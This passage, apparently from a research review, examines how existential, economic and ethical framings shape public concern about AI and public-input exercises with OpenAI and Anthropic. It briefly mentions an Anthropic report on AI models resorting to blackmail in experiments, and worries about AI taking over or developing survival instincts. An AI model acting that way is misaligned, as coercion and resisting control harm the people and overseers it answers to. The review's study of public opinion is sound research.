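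The post also argues that the main result should surprise nobody, because learning one new reason to fear AI rarely makes the other reasons less frightening. It quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year before the study came out. A reader of the post pointed out that distraction might still occur in the other direction, with talk of bias and job loss making people less concerned about extinction.

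### What the ratings leave out

The participants read five headlines and answered straight away. Months of alarming news could have a larger effect, or the small rise in concern could disappear within days. All four groups, including the control group, had also lived through the extinction warnings of 2023. If those warnings had already displaced some everyday worries, the experiments could not have detected it, because they measured only the effect of reading a few more headlines.

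Another difficulty is that the control group read nothing, so the existential group differed from it both in having read about extinction and in having just read several news items about AI. Reading any AI news might make all of AI's risks seem more real, which could hide a small displacement effect. Comparing the existential group with people who read neutral AI headlines would separate the effect of the extinction framing from that of reading AI news.

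The biggest limitation for engagement exercises is the answer format. The distraction hypothesis is about how people divide limited attention, but on a rating scale they can raise one concern without lowering another. Suppose a woman rates job loss at 8 out of 10, and existential headlines raise her rating for extinction from 4 to 6. Her rating for job loss stays at 8, so the experiment records no displacement. If she instead divided 100 votes between the two risks in proportion to her ratings, the headlines would reduce job loss from 67 votes to 57.

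If a survey asks people for their single greatest worry, the same headlines could change one person's answer and not another's. The woman would still name job loss, but a man who had rated job loss at 5 and extinction at 4 would switch to extinction once its rating reached 6, even though he was as worried about his job as before. Mentions of a worry in answers to an open question can also fall without the worry itself lessening, as in the earlier example of a person who voices only two worries.

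Hoes and Gilardi included a ranking by impact in their first experiment and added one by likelihood in the second. Rankings force people to put one thing above another, but the published test of the distraction hypothesis uses the capability, likelihood and impact ratings. The test therefore supports the conclusion that a brief existential framing doesn't reliably lower people's ratings of immediate harms, which is narrower than the claim in the study's title. An experiment that showed the same headlines and then asked "What worries you about AI?" would be closer to what many organisers do.

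The claim about institutions needs different evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, concludes that the Zurich result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open its effect on political agendas, funding and regulators. Two informed readings of American politics address that effect, though neither measures it. Narayanan thinks events have not borne out the claim about institutions either. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and says that campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since then, despite their reluctance to cooperate. The blog post that quotes him argues that the harm runs in the opposite direction, because hostility to AI ethics has made the word "safety" toxic in parts of Washington, which makes it harder to get a hearing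 for existential risk.

### Longer exposure

A later experiment gave people much more to read. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI as thinking and deciding, rather than as software that people use, affects readers' views of AI. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific and randomly assigned them to one of five reading packets. Four were neutral explainers on either language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like terms. The researchers included the fifth, "Doomsday", which warned about the dangers of AI, to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

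The Doomsday packet had seven to eight pages of extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Participants answered questions about their views before and after reading the packet. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people, 97 of them in the Doomsday group. These 97 clearly understood what they read, but people who skim headlines may not.

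After reading the Doomsday packet, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues assessed the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they didn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing.

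The researchers compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers, but their published averages also allow a comparison with the people who read the four neutral packets. The second comparison is a better test because some of the questions asked before the reading differed from those asked after it.

| Outcome | Change after the Doomsday packet | Range of changes after the four neutral packets |
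|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (five-point scale, higher is more positive) | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Confidence in safety testing (five-point scale) | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that humans may lose control (five-point scale) | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| Expectation that AI will replace human work (0 to 1) | 0.00 | −0.01 to +0.02 |

The Doomsday packet, which described AI seeking power, probably made people more worried about losing control of AI, but a change in the questions hid the effect. After reading the packet, people agreed slightly less than before that humans might lose control. However, the later questions contained stronger claims, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off, and agreement fell much further among people who had read neutral explainers.

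If the distraction hypothesis were right, a long text about catastrophe might have lowered people's expectation that AI would replace human workers, but the average across six questions did not change. On one of those questions, the share who thought AI would replace human experts rose by 9 percentage points, although the evidence for that change was inconclusive. However, the questions measured expectations and preferences, and someone can expect AI to replace teachers without being worried about it. The packet was also not purely about catastrophe, since the Hinton article covered the more immediate danger of false information online.

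Human-like language made little or no difference in the main comparison. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the thirteenth. An organiser's choice of topic may therefore matter more than whether the briefing describes a model as "thinking" or "processing".

### A public event at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The event lasted about an hour and covered a single existential-risk argument. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, followed by a 35-minute conversation with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin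 and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' answers from before and after the event. As a co-author, Soares was helping to measure his own persuasiveness.

About 180 people attended the event, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates how persuasive the event was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so the median can jump 20 points when only a few people near the middle move up.

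Estimates changed most among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. The group's average rose by 12 points, compared with 10 among those with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who knew a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Before the event, the groups' estimates had not differed significantly. The pattern fits Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, because one new argument should matter more to someone with few considerations to weigh it against. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so hearing the arguments may have changed how much people thought they had known.

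The attendees chose to come, so the results cannot show how the general public would react. Before anyone spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. They may have been unusually open to the argument, or so convinced already that their agreement could hardly increase. The 15 newcomers were also unusual, because they knew little about the subject but spent an evening hearing about it.

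The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed without the argument. Some people may revise an estimate simply because someone asks for it twice. Others may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, which anonymous voting reduces but cannot remove. A fair comparison would have randomly assigned some attendees to a different talk about AI. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the remaining sample would overstate the change.

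The surveys included no questions about jobs, bias or other everyday harms, so the event provides no direct evidence about displacement. It does suggest that an opening session on extinction can affect members of the same group very differently. The effect could be stronger in a mini-public, where most members may be new to the arguments, than in an audience that already knows them.

### Concern and willingness to act

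People can be concerned about a risk without wanting to do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would best move people to act, for instance by signing a petition or writing to a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

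Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. The study's abstract says existential risk came last "across all demographics", but the detailed results place it last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The moderate result for weapons of mass destruction makes it harder to claim that catastrophe fails to motivate people, since these weapons also threaten mass death, although they are familiar and involve human attackers.

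Unlike the Zurich ratings, this format limits attention, since choosing one message means passing over the other three. People chose messages about existential risk less often than messages about jobs and children. This doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, because everyone saw a mixture of themes and nobody measured whether reading about extinction made the other messages less appealing. It does suggest that extinction competes poorly for most people's attention, at least in messages of this length.

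The scores also only compare the messages with each other. The test had no group that saw no message, so a message that came last may still have persuaded some people to act. It did not record any real petitions or letters. A message about extinction might do badly because people think it implausible, find it too frightening to consider or see nothing they could do about it, and their choices between messages cannot distinguish these reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues favour psychological explanations, including that people avoid thinking about death and have no personal experience of such a disaster. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

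The researchers' own discussion groups cast some doubt on the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone may therefore pick the message about jobs as the most compelling and still never contact a politician about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their study advises campaigners on how to mobilise the public. They consider existential risk a serious danger and want policies that reduce it, so they had no obvious motive to make it look like a weak message. But they set out to find messages that mobilise people, not to find out what people value. A mother who would sign a petition about chatbots and children might still think extinction the worse outcome.

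Their strategy also assumes that the two kinds of concern can reinforce each other. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, they argue, could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such campaigns could instead end with age limits on chatbots, which would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

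## What do economic and ethical framings bring out?

Warnings about job loss make people bring up jobs much more often when they argue about AI, while promises of growth make them do so only slightly less often. Ethical framings persuade more people that biased AI does harm, but researchers have rarely checked whether those people then mention bias themselves. Some pollsters ask people to weigh safety against prosperity in a single question, and the answers can overstate how much prosperity people would give up.

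### Articles on benefits and risks

In an experiment published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers measured how much one news article can change Americans' views of AI. They surveyed 3,165 people in May 2024, using an online panel that resembled the population in age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing more. A second group also read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, and a third read one of similar length on its risks. Both articles covered work, health care, public safety and education. On education, the second group read that AI would tailor teaching to each pupil, and the third read that students might never learn to write.

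Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table compares each group of readers with the control group.

| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for further development | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
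| Belief that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

(The published text gives identical figures for the second and third outcomes, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

The risks article had two to three times as much effect as the benefits article on the first three outcomes. The researchers had expected good news about AI to weaken support for regulation, but it did not, so people can apparently become more hopeful about a technology and still want the government to control it.

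An earlier American experiment found much smaller effects when it used a single sentence instead of an article. Support for developing AI was 58% with no framing, 59% after a positive sentence and 55% after a negative one, even though it said AI could end humanity. The extra detail in a full article probably explains part of the difference.

The articles reveal little about economic framing on its own, because they mixed jobs with medicine, schools and surveillance. The headlines about benefits that Hoes and Gilardi showed one group have the same limitation. The first outcome also covered the same topics that readers had just seen praised or criticised. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but applied no such test to the control group, so the remaining readers may have been more attentive than the controls.

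### Growth and job loss in a politician's words

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested the two economic framings separately in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024, they ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read nothing, and the rest read one of three short statements by a fictional politician about automation and AI. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two.

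Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and wrote two arguments for or against intervention in their own words. The experiment is unusually useful because it recorded what people chose to mention as well as their answers to fixed questions. The table shows the percentage-point difference from people who read no statement.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
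|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Gives a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | No clear change |
| Would sign a petition on the subject | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

Based on the study's totals, roughly 27% of people who read no statement mentioned job losses, compared with about 39% of those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic statement mainly led people to make points in favour of markets and technology, and only slightly reduced the share who raised worries about jobs. Even that small fall is uncertain, because it shrank to half a percentage point when the researchers left out people who had made three or more mistakes on questions about the statement, although leaving them out also makes the groups harder to compare.

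The balanced statement raised mentions of job losses by almost half as much as the pessimistic one, and made people more likely to want intervention. An organiser who gives equal space to hopes and fears therefore can't assume that the two will cancel out.

Because each person could give only two arguments, the experiment also gives some evidence on whether one worry displaces others when people answer in their own words. In Italy, the pessimistic statement raised mentions of job losses by 17 points and lowered other objections to AI by 5. In the United States and Germany, mentions of job losses rose by about 12 and 7 points, and other objections did not fall. The optimistic statement made Americans about 5 points more likely to raise other objections, perhaps because some of them accepted the reassurance about jobs and turned to a different worry. These differences between countries could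 be partly due to chance, since the researchers made many such comparisons.

The results cannot show how the framings affected catastrophic concerns. Battiston and colleagues used an AI model to sort the arguments and instructed it to count existential threats as "security", along with privacy, surveillance and misinformation. They then merged security with other objections. The labour category was also broad, since the instructions gave "The economy will decline" as an example. A research assistant checked the model's sorting of job descriptions and found it 89% accurate, but the study reports no such check for the arguments.

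Just before the experiment, all participants, including the control group, had also estimated how robots and AI would affect employment and written a few sentences about the number of jobs, their quality and pay. The 27% is therefore probably higher than it would be in a survey that had not mentioned work.

The statements did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology, so the extra arguments about job losses seem to reflect people's worry about society more than about themselves. Reading the pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition. All three statements raised support for redistribution by similar amounts. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences, but they did not report whether people still gave different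 arguments.

The optimistic statement reduced mentions of job losses only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and work, and the pessimistic statement increased them mostly among people who had been optimistic. This fits Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers.

### Ethical stories and state legislators

Schiff and Schiff, who study AI governance at Purdue University, compared economic and ethical framings in a setting closer to everyday politics. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States an invitation to a webinar on AI. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information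 with a fact sheet. A control version described the think tank and linked to its website.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% relative to the control email, so a 10% rate would rise to 13%. Expert information did about as well as stories. Emails about social and ethical issues did about as well as those about economics and international competition, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

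The experiment is evidence that an ethical framing can attract legislators' attention as easily as an economic one. It doesn't show which risks they would name afterwards, because a click is only a sign of interest, and a legislator may open a story about a wrongful arrest out of sympathy, curiosity or disbelief. It shows even less about which risks voters would name, since legislators have staff, follow policy for a living and have an obvious professional use for a webinar designed for them.

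Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found that economic themes had an advantage in getting Congress's attention for the public. He analysed about 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public between 2017 and 2019, along with 1,477 by members of Congress. About 19% of the public's tweets discussed innovation and the economy, and 5% discussed ethics. Each theme appeared in 28% of Congress's tweets. Congress tended to follow when the public tweeted more about AI in general or about its economic side, but not when the public tweeted more about ethics.

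These tweets show what people raised without a pollster's question. But people who tweet about AI are a small and unusual part of the public, and the study period ended three years before ChatGPT's release. Schiff also warns that his methods give only limited evidence of cause and effect. Still, if Congress responds mainly to economic talk, an ethical concern can be common among the public yet have little influence on what politicians discuss.

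### Messages about bias, power and justice

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on communication, tested ethical framings on the public in much more detail. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on interviews, discussion groups and three survey experiments with 7,867 adults in total. The researchers did this work between 2022 and 2024, at least a year before publication.

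The survey experiments compared 32 short messages with no message. Some explained that AI learns bias from the data people give it. Others appealed to fairness, rights or justice, or described a system rigged by corporations and the wealthy. Several compared AI to an echo or an amplifier of society's prejudices. Participants then rated statements about AI, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 100-point scale.

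Most of the published effects of the FrameWorks Institute's recommended messages were between 3 and 7 points. Explaining how people take part at every stage of AI development lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4 to 6 points. A message that AI echoes society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. A version that also mentioned the interests of powerful people raised it by 6.5 points. Comparing AI to an amplifier lowered belief that AI is unbiased by 4 points.

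Some of these effects may be due to chance. The researchers tested 32 messages on at least five sets of questions, which makes at least 160 comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, about eight in 160 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results for this, but FrameWorks describes no adjustment in its methods. If the groups were equal in size, only about 225 people read each message, so small effects are also hard to tell from noise.

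The published effects concern people's understanding of AI, such as whether they agree that biased AI can harm minorities. They don't show whether people care more about bias than about other problems. The first survey included a question that had people rank bias in AI against five other issues, including misinformation and cybersecurity, but the report gives no result for that ranking.

The discussion groups come closer to showing what people bring up. In August 2023, 36 people in six groups discussed real uses of AI in policing, health care and child welfare. According to the FrameWorks Institute, these examples moved the conversation from AI as an existential threat to preventing harm. In separate interviews, some people who had feared that AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they read that it has no awareness or consciousness.

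Such a shift may have happened because the examples gave people more concrete harms to talk about, as an emphasis framing would. Or the claim about consciousness may have changed their minds about whether AI could take over, which is closer to persuasion. The FrameWorks Institute regards fear of an AI takeover as a misconception and wanted to push it into the background. But an AI system wouldn't have to be conscious to do something its operators couldn't stop, so the claim about consciousness doesn't address the main worry about loss of control. There were no comparison groups that discussed AI without these materials, so nobody can tell how much the conversation would have shifted anyway.

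### When a question sets safety against prosperity

A pollster can also put an economic and a protective framing into the same question and ask people to choose between them, as the UK Compass survey did in December 2025. Two research organisations, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, designed the survey, and YouGov collected answers from 2,911 British adults (2,774 after weighting). The research organisations' report, *What the UK public thinks about AI*, also advises politicians and campaigners on how to build support for regulation.

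Respondents saw six pairs of statements and chose the one closer to their view. The rest of each row said they were not sure.

| Subject | Protective statement | Other statement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Government should be able to investigate, audit and halt risky systems: 78% | Leading companies can manage safety voluntarily: 10% |
| Copyright | AI companies should need creators' permission and pay them: 70% | Companies need access to keep the UK competitive: 17% |
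| American AI | Relying on it makes the UK too dependent: 69% | It keeps the UK at the cutting edge: 15% |
| Children | Access to AI tools should be tighter: 67% | Using them prepares children for a digital world: 23% |
| Digital identity | It gives officials and companies too much power to track people: 51% | It makes services easier to use: 35% |
| Health records | The NHS should not share them with private companies: 48% | Sharing anonymised data helps to develop treatments: 41% |

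Only the questions about copyright and American AI come close to offering a choice between safety and economic opportunity, though the report's summary describes all these questions that way and says the public picked safety every time. The question about oversight, which produced the largest majority, offered two ways of keeping AI safe and no economic benefit. The NHS question asked people to weigh privacy against better medicine, and they were nearly split.

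Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, and a forced choice between two reasonable positions avoids this. But respondents must then pick one position even if they don't think the two conflict. Someone who thinks strict safety rules would help the economy, because customers buy products they trust, has no way to say so.

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people to choose between safe AI and economic growth. Forty believe the two conflict and would give up growth, and 15 also see a conflict but would accept more risk. The other 45 see no conflict but have to choose anyway, and 30 of them pick safety. The pollster can report that 70% of the public put safety before growth, although only 40% would knowingly sacrifice any growth for it.

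Even the 40 have not said how much growth they would give up. As in the road safety experiments that Slovic reviewed, people may choose safety when the question doesn't state how much growth they would lose, because safety is an easy reason to defend.

The wording of the alternatives can add to the problem. Another UK Compass question asked whether people would rather "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or support business and engineers to drive growth. The first option won 63.5% to 27.1%. The word "unchecked" implies that something is wrong, and a person could easily want both options. The report treats the result as a promising way to argue for AI regulation, but neither option mentions AI.

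The survey also tested five recorded messages, which people scored from 0 to 100 for persuasiveness while they listened and again afterwards. After ten seconds, a message about innovation and growth scored highest, at 62.5, and one about the long-term risks of AI scored lowest, at 53.9. Once people had time to reflect, the growth message scored lowest overall, at 67.1, while one about protecting creators' copyright scored 75.4. An opportunity framing may therefore look stronger in a quick poll than in one that gives people time to think. These scores measure how convincing people found an argument, and someone can find an argument for growth convincing while still worrying about losing a job.

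### Support, concern and what people voice

Most of these researchers asked people to rate, choose or click. Only a few recorded what people mentioned in their own words, and of those, only Battiston and colleagues also randomly assigned people to economic framings. So some common claims about what framings bring out are direct findings, while others are inferences.

| Claim about what people mention | Basis |
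|---|---|
| A job-loss framing makes them mention jobs more | Direct, from a large randomised experiment |
| An opportunity framing makes them mention jobs less | Direct, but the effect is small and uncertain |
| An ethical framing makes them mention bias more | Inference from ratings |
| An ethical framing makes them mention extinction less | Observation in small groups and interviews, with no comparison group |
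| An opportunity framing makes them mention extinction less | Inference, with no direct evidence |

The inference about bias is plausible, since someone who has just read about biased policing software has a fresh example to mention. But a change in people's ratings doesn't necessarily change the risks they raise.

An opportunity framing has a less predictable effect on talk of extinction. Good news about growth might make people think less about catastrophe, or it might prompt them to look for a different objection, as some Americans seem to have done after reading that their jobs were safe.

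## How have prompts, starting statements and moderation shaped public input to AI companies?

When AI companies ask the public for input, the organisers choose the question, write the first statements that people vote on and remove contributions they can't use. In two American exercises from 2023, a question about making AI safe led to calls for oversight and regulation, while a question about rules for a chatbot led to principles about honesty, balance and courtesy. But the exercises also differed in their participants, voting systems and purposes, and people weren't randomly assigned to them. They illustrate how framing could shape public input, but we can't use them to measure how large its effect was.

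### A question about safety

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to involve the public in governing new technology, asked 1,000 Americans about the risks of AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had agreed to consider and respond to the results. According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the participants matched the US population in age, gender, income and region.

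Participants used All Our Ideas, a website that shows people two statements at a time and asks them to pick one. Each statement was meant to complete the sentence "When it comes to making AI safe for the public ...". Participants could also add their own statements for others to vote on.

In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) explain how the website they created turns votes into scores. A statistical model estimates how much each person values each statement. Nobody votes on every pair, and early participants never see statements that others add later, so the model fills the gaps using other people's votes. A statement's score is the estimated chance, out of 100, that it would beat a randomly chosen rival when a randomly chosen participant votes. The Collective Intelligence Project calls this the priority score and describes it more simply, as a ratio of wins to losses.

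By Salganik and Levy's definition, a score of 67 means that a statement would win about two in three votes against other statements. It doesn't mean that 67% of people agree with the statement. Every win for one statement is a loss for another, so the scores average 50 however worried people are.

A statement's score also depends on which other statements it is compared with. Suppose a statement about job loss wins 40% of its votes against statements about governance and 60% against statements about other risks. If the pool is split evenly between these two kinds, the job-loss statement scores 50. If the organisers add governance statements until they make up three-quarters of the pool, it scores 45, even though voters' preferences have not changed.

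The table paraphrases the five highest and five lowest of the 136 statements.

| What people wanted to make sure of | Priority score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and don't rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has controls to check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
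| AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about how it works | 63 |
| People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| The AI just repeats what the user will agree with | 37 |
| AI is regulated like nuclear weapons, because it is dangerous | 35 |
| AI is as free to speak as people are | 33 |
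| AI runs wild, without regulations or disclaimers | 20 |

(The statement about repeating what users agree with has probably lost the word "not". If voters saw it in this form, its low score means that they dislike flattery.)

When the Collective Intelligence Project sorted the statements into 15 categories, the three with the highest average scores were oversight, understanding and governance. All three concern how people handle risks, and they scored higher than all 11 categories of specific risk. Governance was also the largest category, with 32 statements, but its size doesn't explain its high score, because in a larger category more of the votes are between two of its own statements, which pulls its average towards 50.

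The prompt may explain part of the result. People completing a sentence about what they want "to make sure" of will tend to describe a safeguard, whereas people asked "What worries you about AI?" would be more likely to describe a harm. Regulation can also address many harms at once, so people who fear fraud and people who fear extinction can both vote for it. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that people care more about good governance than about the harms it is meant to prevent.

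Misuse ranked highest among the specific risks, followed by poor performance and then "advanced AI", a category that includes AI taking over or developing survival instincts. Social and economic harms, including job losses, came sixth. In answers to the open questions described earlier, however, people mentioned everyday harms far more often than loss of control. The word "safe" may bring dangerous machines to mind more readily than job losses. Voters could also respond to a statement about an AI takeover without having thought of that risk themselves. The order of the categories is somewhat uncertain because misuse included accidental harm, and the category counts add up to 166 for only 136 statements.

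The organisers also concluded that people want to avoid overreliance on AI, but the votes give this only limited support. The top statement covered both overreliance and a wish for people to understand AI, so voters may have been backing either part. The category on thinking skills and creativity came 12th of 15. Six participants later discussed overreliance with OpenAI at a roundtable, where one compared it to people no longer memorising routes because of satellite navigation. OpenAI agreed that the problem needed more thorough evaluation.

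### The organisers' starting statements

The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements. They wanted to find risks that researchers could test AI systems for, so they wrote about types of harm, who is affected, and who should measure and reduce the risks. They were less likely to include a worry that didn't fit this plan, and voters would see an omitted worry only if a participant added it.

If all 136 statements had been available from the start and the website had paired them at random, 90% of votes would have involved at least one of the organisers' statements. Participants added their statements later, so the true figure was probably higher, unless the website showed new statements more often.

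Salganik and Levy describe an older experiment that shows how a list can narrow people's answers. When researchers asked what people value in a job and offered five answers, almost everyone chose one of the five. When they asked without a list, nearly 60% gave an answer that was not one of those five. All Our Ideas is less restrictive because people can add to the list, but in this exercise only 44 additions reached the vote.

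Even so, participants wrote all of the top five statements. They wrote about a third of the pool, so if every statement had been equally likely to reach the top, this would happen only about once in 330 times. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, which provided the platform, concludes that the public expanded the experts' agenda. It is the best evidence that the seed statements did not determine the outcome. The organisers had set out to find risks to test for, but the top concerns went well beyond testing.

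Similar results are common on All Our Ideas, however, whatever the subject. When New York City used it in 2010 to collect ideas for a greener city, participants wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. *Wiki surveys*, a section of Salganik's later textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports that participants' ideas outscore the organisers' in many such surveys. The New York figure is less striking given that participants proposed 464 ideas and the city only 25. Even if the city had rejected half of the proposals, participants would have written about 90% of the ideas put to a vote.

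The winning statements of 2023 may also have done well partly because they were broad. Hardly anyone objects to AI that helps people and doesn't hurt them, and a statement that covers fact-checking, hate speech and violence gives voters more reasons to choose it than a seed statement about one testable harm does. Newer statements may have collected fewer votes, which makes very high and very low scores more likely by chance.

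### The statements that moderators removed

Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, as well as those they could not act on, such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

This rule makes sense for an exercise meant to decide how to test AI systems, because no test could satisfy a demand to give up AI. It becomes a problem when people read the results as a general picture of what the public wants. Other participants could not vote on the removed statement, so its absence from the ranking is not evidence of how popular it was.

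The opposite extreme, a statement that AI should run wild without regulations, did reach the vote and came last by a wide margin. The organisers concluded that people reject a "Wild West". That conclusion is reasonable, but the exercise could not have shown whether people wanted no AI at all, because the most cautious position had been removed before the vote. Readers could easily mistake moderate regulation for the cautious end of public opinion.

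The removed statement might have done badly too. The call to regulate AI like nuclear weapons scored only 35, although it may have lost votes because it was a complete sentence that didn't fit the prompt. However, 30% of Americans in the 2026 Quinnipiac poll wanted a pause in work on powerful systems, but this doesn't show how many people would have voted against AI altogether in 2023.

### A question about a chatbot's rules

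Also in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Anthropic to collect rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was training its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles for deciding which of two possible replies is better. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe having members of the public write an alternative list and then training a model on it.

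Participants saw the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and a description of a program that could talk to users, write essays and computer code, and help with research. They then cast 38,252 votes on statements on Polis, a platform for large online discussions, and contributed 1,127 statements. The two exercises differed in much more than the question.

| | Exercise with OpenAI | Exercise with Anthropic |
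|---|---|---|
| Question | What would make AI safe for the public? | What rules should a chatbot follow? |
| Participants | 1,000 Americans | 1,002 Americans who had read about and discussed generative AI |
| Voting | Choose between two statements | Agree, disagree or pass on each statement |
| Statements after moderation | 136 | 275 |
| Seed statements | 92 | 21 |
| Result | A ranking of concerns | 75 principles for training a model |

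The researchers had also run pilots without seed statements, in which participants were often confused and proposed rules outside the exercise's scope. Seed statements made the contributions more useful by giving people examples of acceptable answers. They are also a form of framing, because people learned from the examples what the exercise was about.

The researchers tried to choose a varied set of 21 seed statements. They labelled three as related to existential risk: AI shouldn't harm anyone, should obey the user and shouldn't threaten humanity. Others covered political balance, free speech, historical injustice and professional advice. Seven of the 21 drew on Anthropic's existing constitution.

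Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made much difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them and 275 statements were available by the end. The voting results support this view. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) reappear in the final principles, alone or merged with other statements. Fewer than half of all statements passed the test for inclusion, so there is no sign that voters favoured the seeds.

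The seeds could still have affected what people wrote. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add one. The earliest contributors had therefore read mostly seeds, and later ones had read statements by people who had read the seeds. The seeds could have influenced later statements in this way even if participants voted down every seed. To detect this influence, the researchers would have had to give another group different seeds.

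Moderation cut the pool by about three-quarters. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or incomprehensible statements, and rewrote others in order to keep them. They also removed rules that training couldn't implement, such as a rule that AI should report illegal activity. The paper doesn't give the number removed for each reason, so readers can't tell whether most were duplicates or demands that didn't fit the exercise.

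The researchers then chose the statements that both groups of voters could accept. Polis had sorted voters into two groups by their votes, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, just below the cutoff of about 0.723. A statement that 95% of one group and 60% of the other support scores only 0.57, despite majority support in both. The researchers set the cutoff so that the public's list would contain 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

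This rule prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes contested values. One starting statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither made the final list. Principles such as being friendly, truthful and easy to understand did much better.

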